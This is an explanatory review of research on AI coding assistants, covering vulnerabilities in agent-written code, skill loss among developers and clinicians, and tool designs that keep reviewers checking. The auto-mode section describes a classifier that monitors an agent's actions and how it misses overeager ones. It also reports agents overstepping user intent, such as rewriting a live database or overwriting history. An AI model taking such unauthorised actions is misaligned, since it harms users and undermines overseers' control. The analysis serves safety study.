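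The researchers later added a request for a security review to the end of 38 saved conversations. Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 cases of insecure protocol settings and 42% of the missing address checks, but on the Gmail task it missed several flaws completely. Copilot could therefore have supplied some of the protections it had left out. As with the wrong diagnoses in Jaiswal and colleagues' study, a developer who doesn't ask may never learn about a problem that the model can identify.

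For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The tasks had no explicit security requirements. According to the paper's main findings, none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, even though they had just been discussing it. One passage gives the number who didn't mention it as 12.

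Only two developers caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that a function for updating user profiles took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could have changed another person's profile by entering that person's ID. The task description had asked for a user ID in the request, and the agent followed it without warning about the danger. This was arguably deference, since the agent presumably knew enough to recognize the risk. The second developer asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a kind of attack that the developer had not considered.

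Bappy and colleagues argue that assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. Leaving security out of the first prompt does no harm if the developer checks for it later, but most of the developers in their study didn't check later either. However, the study had no comparison group, and the same people might have overlooked the same problems when coding by hand. They also had little at stake. One participant was satisfied with the agent's code in the session but said it would not have satisfied him at work.

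### Vulnerabilities in real projects

Evidence from actual work looks worse for AI. For the SWE-chat dataset, Baumann and colleagues ran the scanner Semgrep on each project before and after every commit and counted the security warnings that appeared or disappeared in the changed files.

| Who wrote the committed code | New warnings per 1,000 added lines | Warnings removed per 1,000 added lines |
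|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Developer and agent both contributed | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent wrote nearly all of it (at least 99%) | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Commits written almost wholly by agents introduced roughly one apparent vulnerability for every 2,100 lines, compared with one for every 8,300 in human-only commits, a rate about 3.8 times as high. The data run to September 2026, so they include much newer agents than the experiments do.

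The rate for shared work was close to the human-only rate, even though agents could have written most of that code. Perhaps developers who edit an agent's code also notice its flaws. But several other differences between the commits could explain the gap:

- The scanner detects suspicious patterns, not confirmed vulnerabilities. It can raise false alarms and miss real flaws, as the experimenters found with other scanners.
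- A single rule produced a third of the new warnings. It applies to settings files for GitHub's automation service that refer to outside code by a label, which the owner of that code could later point at something harmful. If agents create more of these files, the comparison partly measures what kind of file they were writing.
- The rates are not adjusted for the programming language, the project or the task. Developers may leave everything to an agent mainly when they are building something new, and new code may trigger more warnings than small changes to old code.
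- Developers decide for themselves how much to delegate. Those who delegate everything may know less about security, or may be working on prototypes where it matters less.
- As with SWE-chat's survival figures, the sample covers only developers who chose to publish their sessions.

The size of the commits may matter too. The overall rate was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If 0.13 is an average over all added lines, the commits written almost wholly by agents supplied at most about 6% of the lines, although they came from 41% of the sessions, so the other commits must have been much larger. The 55% share of committed lines that agents wrote would then have to be an average across sessions. A developer who commits a copied library or a generated data file can add thousands of lines at once with few warnings, which would lower the human-only rate without making handwritten code any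 safer.

The comparison is therefore a reason to look closely at code that agents write alone, but it doesn't show that using an agent causes a nearly fourfold increase in vulnerabilities.

### From vulnerable code to a loop

The loop hypothesis holds in security only if models write vulnerable code, developers miss it, and the same developers miss more of it as months pass. Measuring only the finished code can't separate these claims, because the code can stay as secure as before if developers check less but the model improves. Jost and colleagues' result for Gemini is consistent with careful checking, and also with a good model and hardly any checking.

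There is strong evidence that models write vulnerable code. Mousavi and colleagues cite earlier studies that found security flaws in about 40% of Copilot's suggestions, about 30% of AI-generated snippets in GitHub projects, and about 70% of ChatGPT's code for security APIs. These studies tested older models, and the 40% and 70% figures come from tasks that researchers chose because they were risky. None of these figures can be compared with SWE-chat's rate, which counts warnings per line in ordinary work. Whether models write less secure code than developers would have written alone is much less clear, since the unassisted professionals in both 2026 experiments also left many vulnerabilities.

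The evidence that developers miss vulnerabilities is also strong, but they miss them in their own code too. Knowledge seems to make some difference. On the SQL task in Perry and colleagues' experiment, people with security experience copied about 7% of the assistant's answers into their code, while the others copied 25%. The main evidence that AI makes people overlook more comes from the confidence ratings in that experiment. In the 2026 experiments, people were overconfident both with and without AI, with no clear difference between the two.

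None of these studies shows that developers miss more vulnerabilities over time. The experiments lasted from about an hour to two weeks, and none tested the same people again months later. Reviewers of agents' pull requests on GitHub commented less as they gained experience, but nobody counted the vulnerabilities they let through. The developers Bappy and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether AI was making them less aware of security. One said, "I become lazy with AI tools", and admitted they no longer read code line by line.

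To test directly whether developers check code less carefully as they get used to an assistant, researchers could give the same developers comparable code with planted vulnerabilities when they start using one and again six months later. A rising number of vulnerabilities in real projects would not be enough to show that developers are checking less carefully. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code grew from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months. If such code is less secure, the number of vulnerabilities will rise even if every developer checks as carefully as before.

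## How AI assistance affects programming skill

A developer can miss an error because they didn't look carefully or because they wouldn't have recognised it. The loop hypothesis involves both, since its last premise is that months of light checking leave developers worse at finding errors when they do look. Finding errors depends on other programming skills, especially reading code and debugging.

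### Three kinds of skill change

Developers could end up without a skill in three ways. A junior developer who has always let an agent write database queries may never learn how they work. A senior developer who used to write them well may lose the ability after two years without practice. Or the skill may stop mattering, as writing processor instructions by hand did for most programmers once compilers could translate code into those instructions.

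Each claim needs its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Developers never acquire the skill | Assign learners at random to work with or without AI, then test everyone without it, ideally weeks later |
| Developers lose the skill through disuse | Test skilled people without AI before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with similar people who kept practising |
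| Developers no longer need the skill | Check whether people without the skill do the job as well as people with it when both have AI, including catching the AI's mistakes |

### Learning a new library with AI

The best evidence on learning comes from a randomised trial. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The tasks were to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and to fetch records and handle any that were missing. None had used Trio before.

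All participants had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, code reading and the concepts behind Trio. The quiz didn't test code writing, because a developer can easily look up syntax.

The developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

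The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, everyone with the assistant completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The largest gap was on the debugging questions and the smallest on code reading. This comparison is less reliable than the overall result because Shen and Tamkin had not planned it and each type of question made up only part of a short quiz. A plausible reason for the large debugging gap is that developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, typically three compared with one for developers with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio runs several jobs at once, so fixing them meant learning what the quiz tested.

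Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, although the paper's table shows that 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so general experience evidently didn't make up for the missed practice with Trio.

The trial shows that people learned less with AI, but it can't show that they lost skills, because they had no skill with Trio beforehand. The paper blurs this distinction by referring to an "erosion" of skills, and other researchers have repeated the mistake. *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites the trial as evidence of "skill atrophy", which it describes as the gradual deterioration of abilities that people don't practise.

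The developers also took the quiz right after an hour or less of work. They might have caught up or fallen further behind after a few weeks of using Trio. They had little reason to learn the library, since they received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible. A developer who expected to maintain the code might have paid more attention.

### How people used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups:

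| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had AI write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
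| Repeatedly had AI debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three groups averaged about 69%, slightly above the developers without AI. This may suggest, but does not establish, that a developer who asks for explanations can use AI without learning less.

The trial doesn't establish that the way participants used the assistant affected their scores, because they chose how to use it. Those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers or more curious, and those who kept asking for help with debugging may already have been struggling. Comparing the more engaged half of the AI group with everybody in the other group is also unfair, because the other group included uninterested people too. Anthropic likewise draws no causal link between usage patterns and scores in its summary.

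People who typed out the assistant's code by hand did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it. This small piece of evidence suggests that slowing developers down is probably not enough to make them learn.

According to *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), Sankaranarayanan compared people who had unrestricted AI help with people whose AI help was more structured. The two groups were equally productive at first, but when they later had to maintain code without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the structured group. This suggests that the form of AI help affects how well people can work without it, at least soon afterwards.

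### Whether the gap lasts

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave 55 computer science students three short tasks in C, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The students then answered ten questions about the tasks from memory. The researchers repeated this test after two days.

| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
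| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

Both groups forgot very little in two days, so the ChatGPT users apparently learned less at the start rather than forgetting faster. Some questions were about details of the submitted code, which a developer could normally look up, so the scores only partly measure programming skill. Bergh and colleagues also cite an earlier study of people learning Python, in which AI made no significant difference to retention, either immediately or a week later.

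These experiments used chat assistants, which leave more of the work to the person than agents do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their files, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Afterwards, the students answered questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and how changing a particular line would affect the page.

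In a study by Balepur and colleagues, students who used a coding agent produced more accurate pages in less time than students who used a chatbot, but they understood their code much less well. They then had to add features, such as a reset button, without the agent. They started from better code but did not do much better than the chatbot users. After accounting for the quality of the first version, the researchers found that students who understood their code were more successful at extending it.

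Reviewing the agent's edits didn't fully make up for not writing the code. The seven students who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by sending another prompt. But those seven still scored below the average chatbot user, and they had known more about web programming beforehand. The experiment measured how well students understood one program, not whether they became better or worse programmers.

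### Whether experienced developers lose skill

No published study appears to have measured experienced programmers' unaided skill before and after a long period of using AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly concludes that the evidence of lost skill in software engineering consists of industry usage data and people's own reports.

Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 was the closest thing to a natural experiment. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, who found that losing access had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian developers' output. Less experienced developers improved, although developers closed fewer issues. This is weak evidence against lost skill, because ChatGPT had been available for only about four months, the study covered a short period, and developers can keep up their output while getting worse at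 finding errors.

A proper test would be hard to run now because many developers don't want to work without AI, as METR found when it tried to repeat its productivity trial. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

### Endoscopists working without AI

The closest measured case comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

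Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy in late 2021. The AI was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

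These doctors had the skill beforehand, since each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

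Workload is harder to rule out. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may simply have been busier. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and that the rate at which they detected advanced growths did not fall significantly. But advanced growths were rare, so the study could easily have missed a change in that rate.

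Three months also seems very little time for decades of skill to fade. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively when there were none. That would be closer to complacency than to lost skill, and it might disappear soon after they stopped using AI.

A Norwegian trial is consistent with this explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

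| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days when researchers measured their unassisted work on others. But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a real loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall to about 23%. The AI also made no measurable difference to their work while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

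*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Even if that result is correct, it may be a poor guide to programming. A doctor using AI still steers the camera and looks at every image, whereas a developer using an agent may stop writing and debugging code almost entirely. Developers could therefore lose more skill than doctors, but nobody has measured whether they do.

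### What developers report

Surveys can show whether developers are getting less practice, a condition for losing skill through disuse. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports surveys of professional engineers from October 2024 and April 2025, with 95 people taking part in both. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used an assistant. Average answers for debugging and reviewing stayed near "about the same", but the balance of work shifted from creating code towards checking it.

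This shift could preserve or even improve people's verification skill if they learn to find errors mainly by reviewing code, but reviewing may not be enough if they learn mainly by writing code and fixing their own mistakes. Vella and Blincoe also asked participants about skill development, but the paper does not include their answers.

Some of the engineers' comments fit the loop hypothesis. One said that six months earlier they had used the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking". Others said that checking now took more of their time.

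Practice may have declined further as agents spread. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) asked 48 people, mostly software engineers, to rate their work with and without AI. They reported that with AI they broke down problems less, read less documentation and less often used a debugger, a tool that runs a program one line at a time. The differences were larger among people with at least five years' experience. This could mean that the most skilled developers are losing the most practice, or that the less experienced respondents never formed these habits, since most of them had spent no more than two years programming without AI.

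For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. Participants decided whether to use AI on a task mainly by whether they could check the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". Developers who really follow this rule should use AI less as their skill declines, which would slow the loop.

The rule only works if developers know what they can't check. Someone who reads `email.lower()` and finds nothing wrong will believe they have checked it, even if they never thought to look at the stored addresses. People in the security experiments were often confident in code that had serious flaws. The 13 interviewees, recruited partly through personal contacts, were also describing their own habits and may have described themselves as more careful than they are.

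### How declining skill changes the value of checking

Under the checking rule, a developer who is worse at finding errors gets less out of each check. With the earlier figures for the login fix, checking is worthwhile only if the developer finds more than half of the defects:

0.10 × *s* × 300 minutes > 15 minutes, so *s* > 0.5

A developer who finds 70% of defects saves 21 minutes per check. If this ability fell by the same proportion as the quiz scores in the Trio experiment, from 67 to 50, the developer would find about 52% of defects, and a check would save 15.7 minutes, barely more than the time it takes. This only illustrates how a moderate difference in skill could matter, because a quiz score isn't a rate of finding defects.

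If the developer's skill declined slightly more, or if they read code more slowly and each check took 17 minutes, skipping the check would be rational, even for a diligent developer who didn't trust the assistant blindly. They would then get even less practice, and the assistant would look more reliable because they would find fewer of its errors, as in the earlier example of escaped defects.

This calculation leaves out the value of staying in practice. At a 70% find rate, each check saves six minutes more than it takes. If the developer makes 200 such changes a year, being able to check them saves 20 hours. Practice that kept the find rate from falling below half would therefore be worth up to 20 hours a year, even if it found no defects itself. A developer under pressure to finish this week's work may overlook that.

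Better models reduce the value of a developer's skill in checking code. Where defects become so rare that even a skilled developer's check is not worth the effort, that skill is no longer needed.

### Whether higher-level skills can replace debugging

People often respond to worries about lost skill by saying that developers will instead need higher-level abilities, such as designing systems and deciding what to build. One student in Balepur and colleagues' experiment asked, "What's the point of learning all this", given that AI could build the program anyway.

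The experiment partly supports this view for producing code. Students who knew more about web programming did better on the first task with the chatbot, but not with the agent, which brought nearly everyone to a high score. Knowledge of web programming also strongly predicted how well students understood their code, even when an agent had written it, but it did not clearly predict how well the agent users could extend their code.

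*Echoes of AI* (2025) collected 151 solutions to programming tasks, nearly all from professionals. Skill with AI assistants helped, but proficiency in Java, the language of the tasks, mattered more. Current agents are much stronger than the assistants in that study and may have reduced the advantage of knowing the language.

Debugging is a harder test for the reply because it combines several abilities. If Ana reports that she can't log in, a current agent with access to the database could probably find the capital letter in her stored address within minutes. The developer would not need to step through the login function line by line, so that part of debugging may well fall out of common use, as writing processor instructions did.

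But to catch the problem before Ana reports it, a developer reviewing the fix would have to wonder whether all the stored addresses are in lower case. Spotting this is arguably a higher-level skill than remembering Python's syntax, since it depends on knowing how the whole system behaves. Developers have traditionally gained much of this knowledge by debugging, though, and it is unclear whether they can gain it another way.

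The Trio experiment gives some reason for doubt. Developers without AI dealt with more errors themselves, and their advantage was greatest on the debugging questions. Bastos and Ribeiro describe a related "formative paradox": junior developers believe employers increasingly want critical judgement, but learning through AI can be too shallow to develop it.

Programmers could safely forget how to write processor instructions because compilers rarely get them wrong. But whether developers can safely forget how to debug depends on how often agents make mistakes that neither the agents nor the automated tests catch. Researchers could test whether debugging skill helps developers catch such mistakes by planting faults that the tests miss, then giving the programs and the same agent to developers who still debug by hand and developers who have stopped. If both groups found equally many faults, developers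 could stop debugging by hand without getting worse at checking an agent's work.

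## Tool and workflow designs that keep developers checking

The loop depends on developers checking less as their trust grows, and on their never learning about the errors they miss. Tool makers and teams can change both conditions without changing the model.

| Design | Premise it attacks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An automated check for routine actions, with people kept for plans | Trust and habituation lower checking | Company data and a controlled test |
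| Effort before acceptance | Trust lowers checking, and disuse weakens skill | Experiments outside coding and with students |
| Cues that point to doubtful code | Problems go unnoticed | Surveys and a few experiments |
| Planted errors, returned defect reports, reviewer rotation | Unchecked errors never return as evidence | Proposals, argued from how the loop works |
| Independent tests, scanners and AI reviewers | Unchecked errors never return as evidence | Small experiments and records of real reviews |

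### Replacing routine prompts with an automated check

A developer who answers a hundred permission prompts a day has little attention left for an important one. Claude Code's auto mode removes most of these prompts by using a classifier to allow or block each risky action, so the developer can review plans and finished changes instead.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode worked at launch. Edits to files inside the project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, ran immediately. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and internet access, went to the classifier. Users could still exempt specific harmless commands, but auto mode ignored very broad allow-rules because a rule that permits any Python program, for example, would let the agent bypass the classifier.

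The classifier is itself a language model, and it works in two stages. The first stage quickly allows or blocks each action, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons through the case before making the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. The classifier has to judge whether the user authorised an action, not just whether the action would help. Suppose the developer writes that customers can't log in with capital letters, and the agent tries to rewrite every address in the live database. The request doesn't mention stored addresses, so the classifier should block the command.

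After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Users can also keep particular decisions for themselves. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, an explicit "ask" rule still prompts the user in auto mode, so a team could use one to require approval for any command that touches customer data.

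Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also increased the share of overeager actions that the classifier missed, from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine of the 52. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

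In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An attentive developer would rarely make this mistake, because they know what they meant by the request.

### Comparing auto mode with manual approval

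In the flagged sessions described earlier, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if its grade was at least 7, which meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from its database.

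The comparison reflects users' own choice of mode, and it also depends on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose six in every 10,000 sessions cause serious harm in each mode. If the systems flag 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto-mode sessions, including every harmful one, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions are harmful, even though the modes are equally safe. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in each mode.

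The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence because the classifier and the testers judged the same dangerous commands. The classifier's block rate also did not change with session length.

Developers who use auto mode still have to trust a second model, the classifier. A developer who sees no prompts also sees few of the classifier's mistakes, and may come to trust it because nothing seems to go wrong, the same poor reason people come to trust an agent. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt.

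Auto mode also doesn't check whether the code is good. It allows edits inside the project because developers can review them later, and the login fix that locks Ana out is one of those edits. Auto mode can therefore replace permission prompts, which never protected Ana either, but developers still need to review the code.

Whether code review improves depends on what developers do with the attention they save. Users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, so reviewing plans seems a sensible use of that attention. Anthropic's announcement reports that auto mode users complete more pull requests, which gives reviewers more to do, but not whether people read plans or diffs more carefully once the prompts are gone.

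### Requiring effort before acceptance

Forcing functions take the opposite approach and make people stop and think before deciding, as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out does in medicine.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to discourage people from accepting an AI's suggestions without thinking. The 199 participants, recruited online, saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, and a quarter of the time it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or make their own choice first.

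| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement, across all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing functions helped, but people who used them still did much worse than people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong. The three kinds of forcing function didn't differ significantly. A stricter measure counted people as following the AI only if they also took its replacement. On that measure, the drop from 30% to 26% could easily have been due to chance.

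Forcing functions also did not raise overall accuracy. The AI was usually right, so there were few wrong suggestions to catch, and people may have rejected some correct ones. This suggests reserving forcing functions for changes where a missed error would do serious damage, such as a rewrite of the customer database.

People found the forcing functions more complex. Across the designs, people who trusted and liked the AI less tended to do better when it was wrong. A company that keeps the features its users like best may therefore remove the ones that protect them. On the stricter measure, the benefit was clear only among people who enjoy demanding mental work.

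A developer applying the "choose first" version to a login bug could write down the likely cause before reading the agent's fix. They should not share the note with the agent at first, because Jaiswal and colleagues found that a wrong diagnosis in the request can mislead a model.

*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies that tested similar ideas on programming students. In the first, 82 students each used one of eight interfaces. The ordinary one showed the AI's code with an explanation. The other seven made students do something before they could use the code, such as type it out, put scrambled lines in order or predict the value of a variable. Students then solved similar problems without AI.

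The best average score was 58, for an interface that asked students what each step should do before showing its code. Students using the ordinary interface averaged 32, but the groups had only 10 or 11 students each, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the second study, 42 students used improved versions of two of the techniques as well as the ordinary interface. Again, scores did not differ significantly between interfaces. One technique, which combined predicting values with explaining code, took 21 minutes on average, compared with 8 for the ordinary interface.

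The question-and-answer technique improved students' judgement of how well they could code without AI. That could matter for the loop, because developers who know what they can't check have a reason to ask for help. But neither study measured whether students got better at catching an AI's mistakes, and professionals under a deadline may tolerate much less delay than students would.

Reviewers can also start responding to forcing functions out of habit. If a tool requires them to write a sentence on why each change is safe, after fifty changes they may type "looks fine" without thinking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a forcing function can improve the average result in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to enter meaningless text. It adds that if the deadline stays impossibly tight, the extra step may leave less time to think about the most serious cases.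 *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much disruption can reduce people's performance or their trust in the tool.

### Pointing reviewers to doubtful code

A developer who has time to check only 20 of an agent's 100 changes needs to know which 20 to check. One idea is to highlight the code the model generated with the most uncertainty. A language model assigns a probability to each small piece of text it writes, so a tool can mark the pieces with low probabilities.

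Highlighting code based on the model's probabilities doesn't seem to work well. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, cite a study in which such highlighting didn't change programmers' behaviour, although they note that cues flagging likely errors can direct attention. A likely reason is that the probability reflects how expected a piece of code is, not whether it suits the project. `email.lower()` is so common that a model could assign it a very high probability even when using it would lock Ana out. A more useful cue might be a note that the change depends on stored addresses the agent never looked at.

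Longer explanations, another possible cue to check, may mainly make people more trusting. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers accepted or rejected code changes with different amounts of explanation from an AI reviewer, and fuller explanations raised their trust. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether explanations helped them detect bad recommendations, so the extra trust may not have been justified.

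Reviewers themselves want different evidence when they think an AI wrote the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests:

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
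| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Want a summary of what AI generated and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| Want a person to state that they can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

Respondents were also more likely to run or inspect tests for AI-written code (65% against 52%), even though fewer accepted tests as sufficient. This makes sense if they suspect that a test repeats the assumption behind the code. When asked why AI-written changes were harder to approve, they most often mentioned missing knowledge of the project, which also caused the problem with Ana's login.

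These answers describe careful reviewers, but people don't always review the way they say they do. In the GitHub study by Yu and colleagues, reviewers were approving agents' pull requests more often than human ones by mid-2025. Relying on their own reasoning also works only while developers can reason well about the code, and long use of an assistant might weaken that ability.

Labelling code as AI-written may do little to keep developers checking it. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. Accurate labels would also be hard to produce because, as *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out, prompting, generation and manual editing can be intertwined. If nearly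 every change carried the label, reviewers would probably stop noticing it.

Rahman and colleagues suggest more specific cues. A review tool could distinguish tests that an agent merely generated from tests whose expected results someone had checked, and mark unverified claims in the description. They present these as proposals and didn't test their benefits in the survey.

### Returning evidence of missed errors

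Developers can't learn from the errors they miss unless something reveals them. Three proposed ways to reveal them are planted errors, returned defect reports and reviewer rotation. The case made here for using these with professional developers is based on reasoning about the mutual complacency loop, not on trials.

A team can plant known errors in some of the changes that developers review, then remove any the developers miss before the code reaches customers. Because the team knows where the errors are, it can calculate what share of them each developer finds, which it can't do with ordinary checking.

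Suppose a team plants 20 errors over three months and a developer finds six. The estimated find rate is 30%, but with only 20 errors that estimate is very uncertain, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. The developer would have only a 2.5% chance of finding six or more if the true rate were 12%, and the same chance of finding six or fewer if it were 54%.

The same estimate helps to judge how many real defects the developer missed. If the developer also found three real defects in those changes, a find rate of 30% implies that the changes contained about ten, so the developer missed about seven. At 54% the total would be about six, and at 12% about 25. The real range is wider, because the number of real defects found also varies by chance.

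Even this rough estimate of 30% suggests that the team needs a better check or a different reviewer. In the earlier example of the login fix, a 15-minute check was worthwhile only if the developer found more than half of the defects. But the interval just includes 50%, so this conclusion is uncertain. If the team planted 80 errors and the developer found 24, the interval would narrow to about 20% to 41%, which is entirely below 50%.

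Small numbers of planted errors also make it hard to detect a decline in skill. A developer who finds 14 of 20 in January and 10 of 20 in June may have become worse, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance. Combining results from a whole team would show more clearly whether the team had declined, though not whether any one person had.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If most are misspelled variable names, the find rate will be high but won't measure how well developers catch problems like Ana's. A better planted error would be a lower-casing fix in a copy of the project whose database contains capital letters. Someone has to design these errors, and it would be embarrassing if one reached customers.

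Reviewers may also resent planted errors. Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested an interface that put three or four errors into the AI's code and asked students to fix them. Students rated it significantly more frustrating than the ordinary interface (73 against 47 out of 100), and six of the 11 who used it said the errors caused confusion. But those students had errors in every piece of code, and professionals who met one every week or two might mind less. Knowing that any change could contain a planted error would also give reviewers a reason to keep looking when real defects are rare.

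Returned defect reports show developers errors they have already missed. When a user complains, someone traces the problem to the change that caused it and sends the report to the person who approved that change. This would reduce the most misleading part of the loop, in which missed errors make the assistant look more reliable than it is.

Tracing each defect takes work, and a defect may have several causes. If managers use the reports to assign blame, reviewers may protect themselves by blocking harmless changes or avoiding risky ones. The reports also arrive late and cover only the problems that somebody notices.

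Rotation gives a project's reviews to someone who hasn't approved dozens of the agent's changes without apparent trouble, but a newcomer knows less about the code. Suppose a familiar reviewer has become relaxed and checks only 30% of changes, but finds 70% of the defects in those, which is 21% of all defects. A newcomer who finds only 40% would have to check more than half of the changes to do better. Rotation would also remove the person most likely to remember that the sign-up page once stored addresses exactly as customers typed them. Keeping the first reviewer and rotating a second may work better.

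### Independent checks

Checks that don't depend on the developer's attention can find errors even after the developer has become complacent, but some users have hardly any such checks. O'Brien and colleagues analysed 527 researchers' accounts of a programming task they had done with AI. Just over half mentioned running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the checks they reported.

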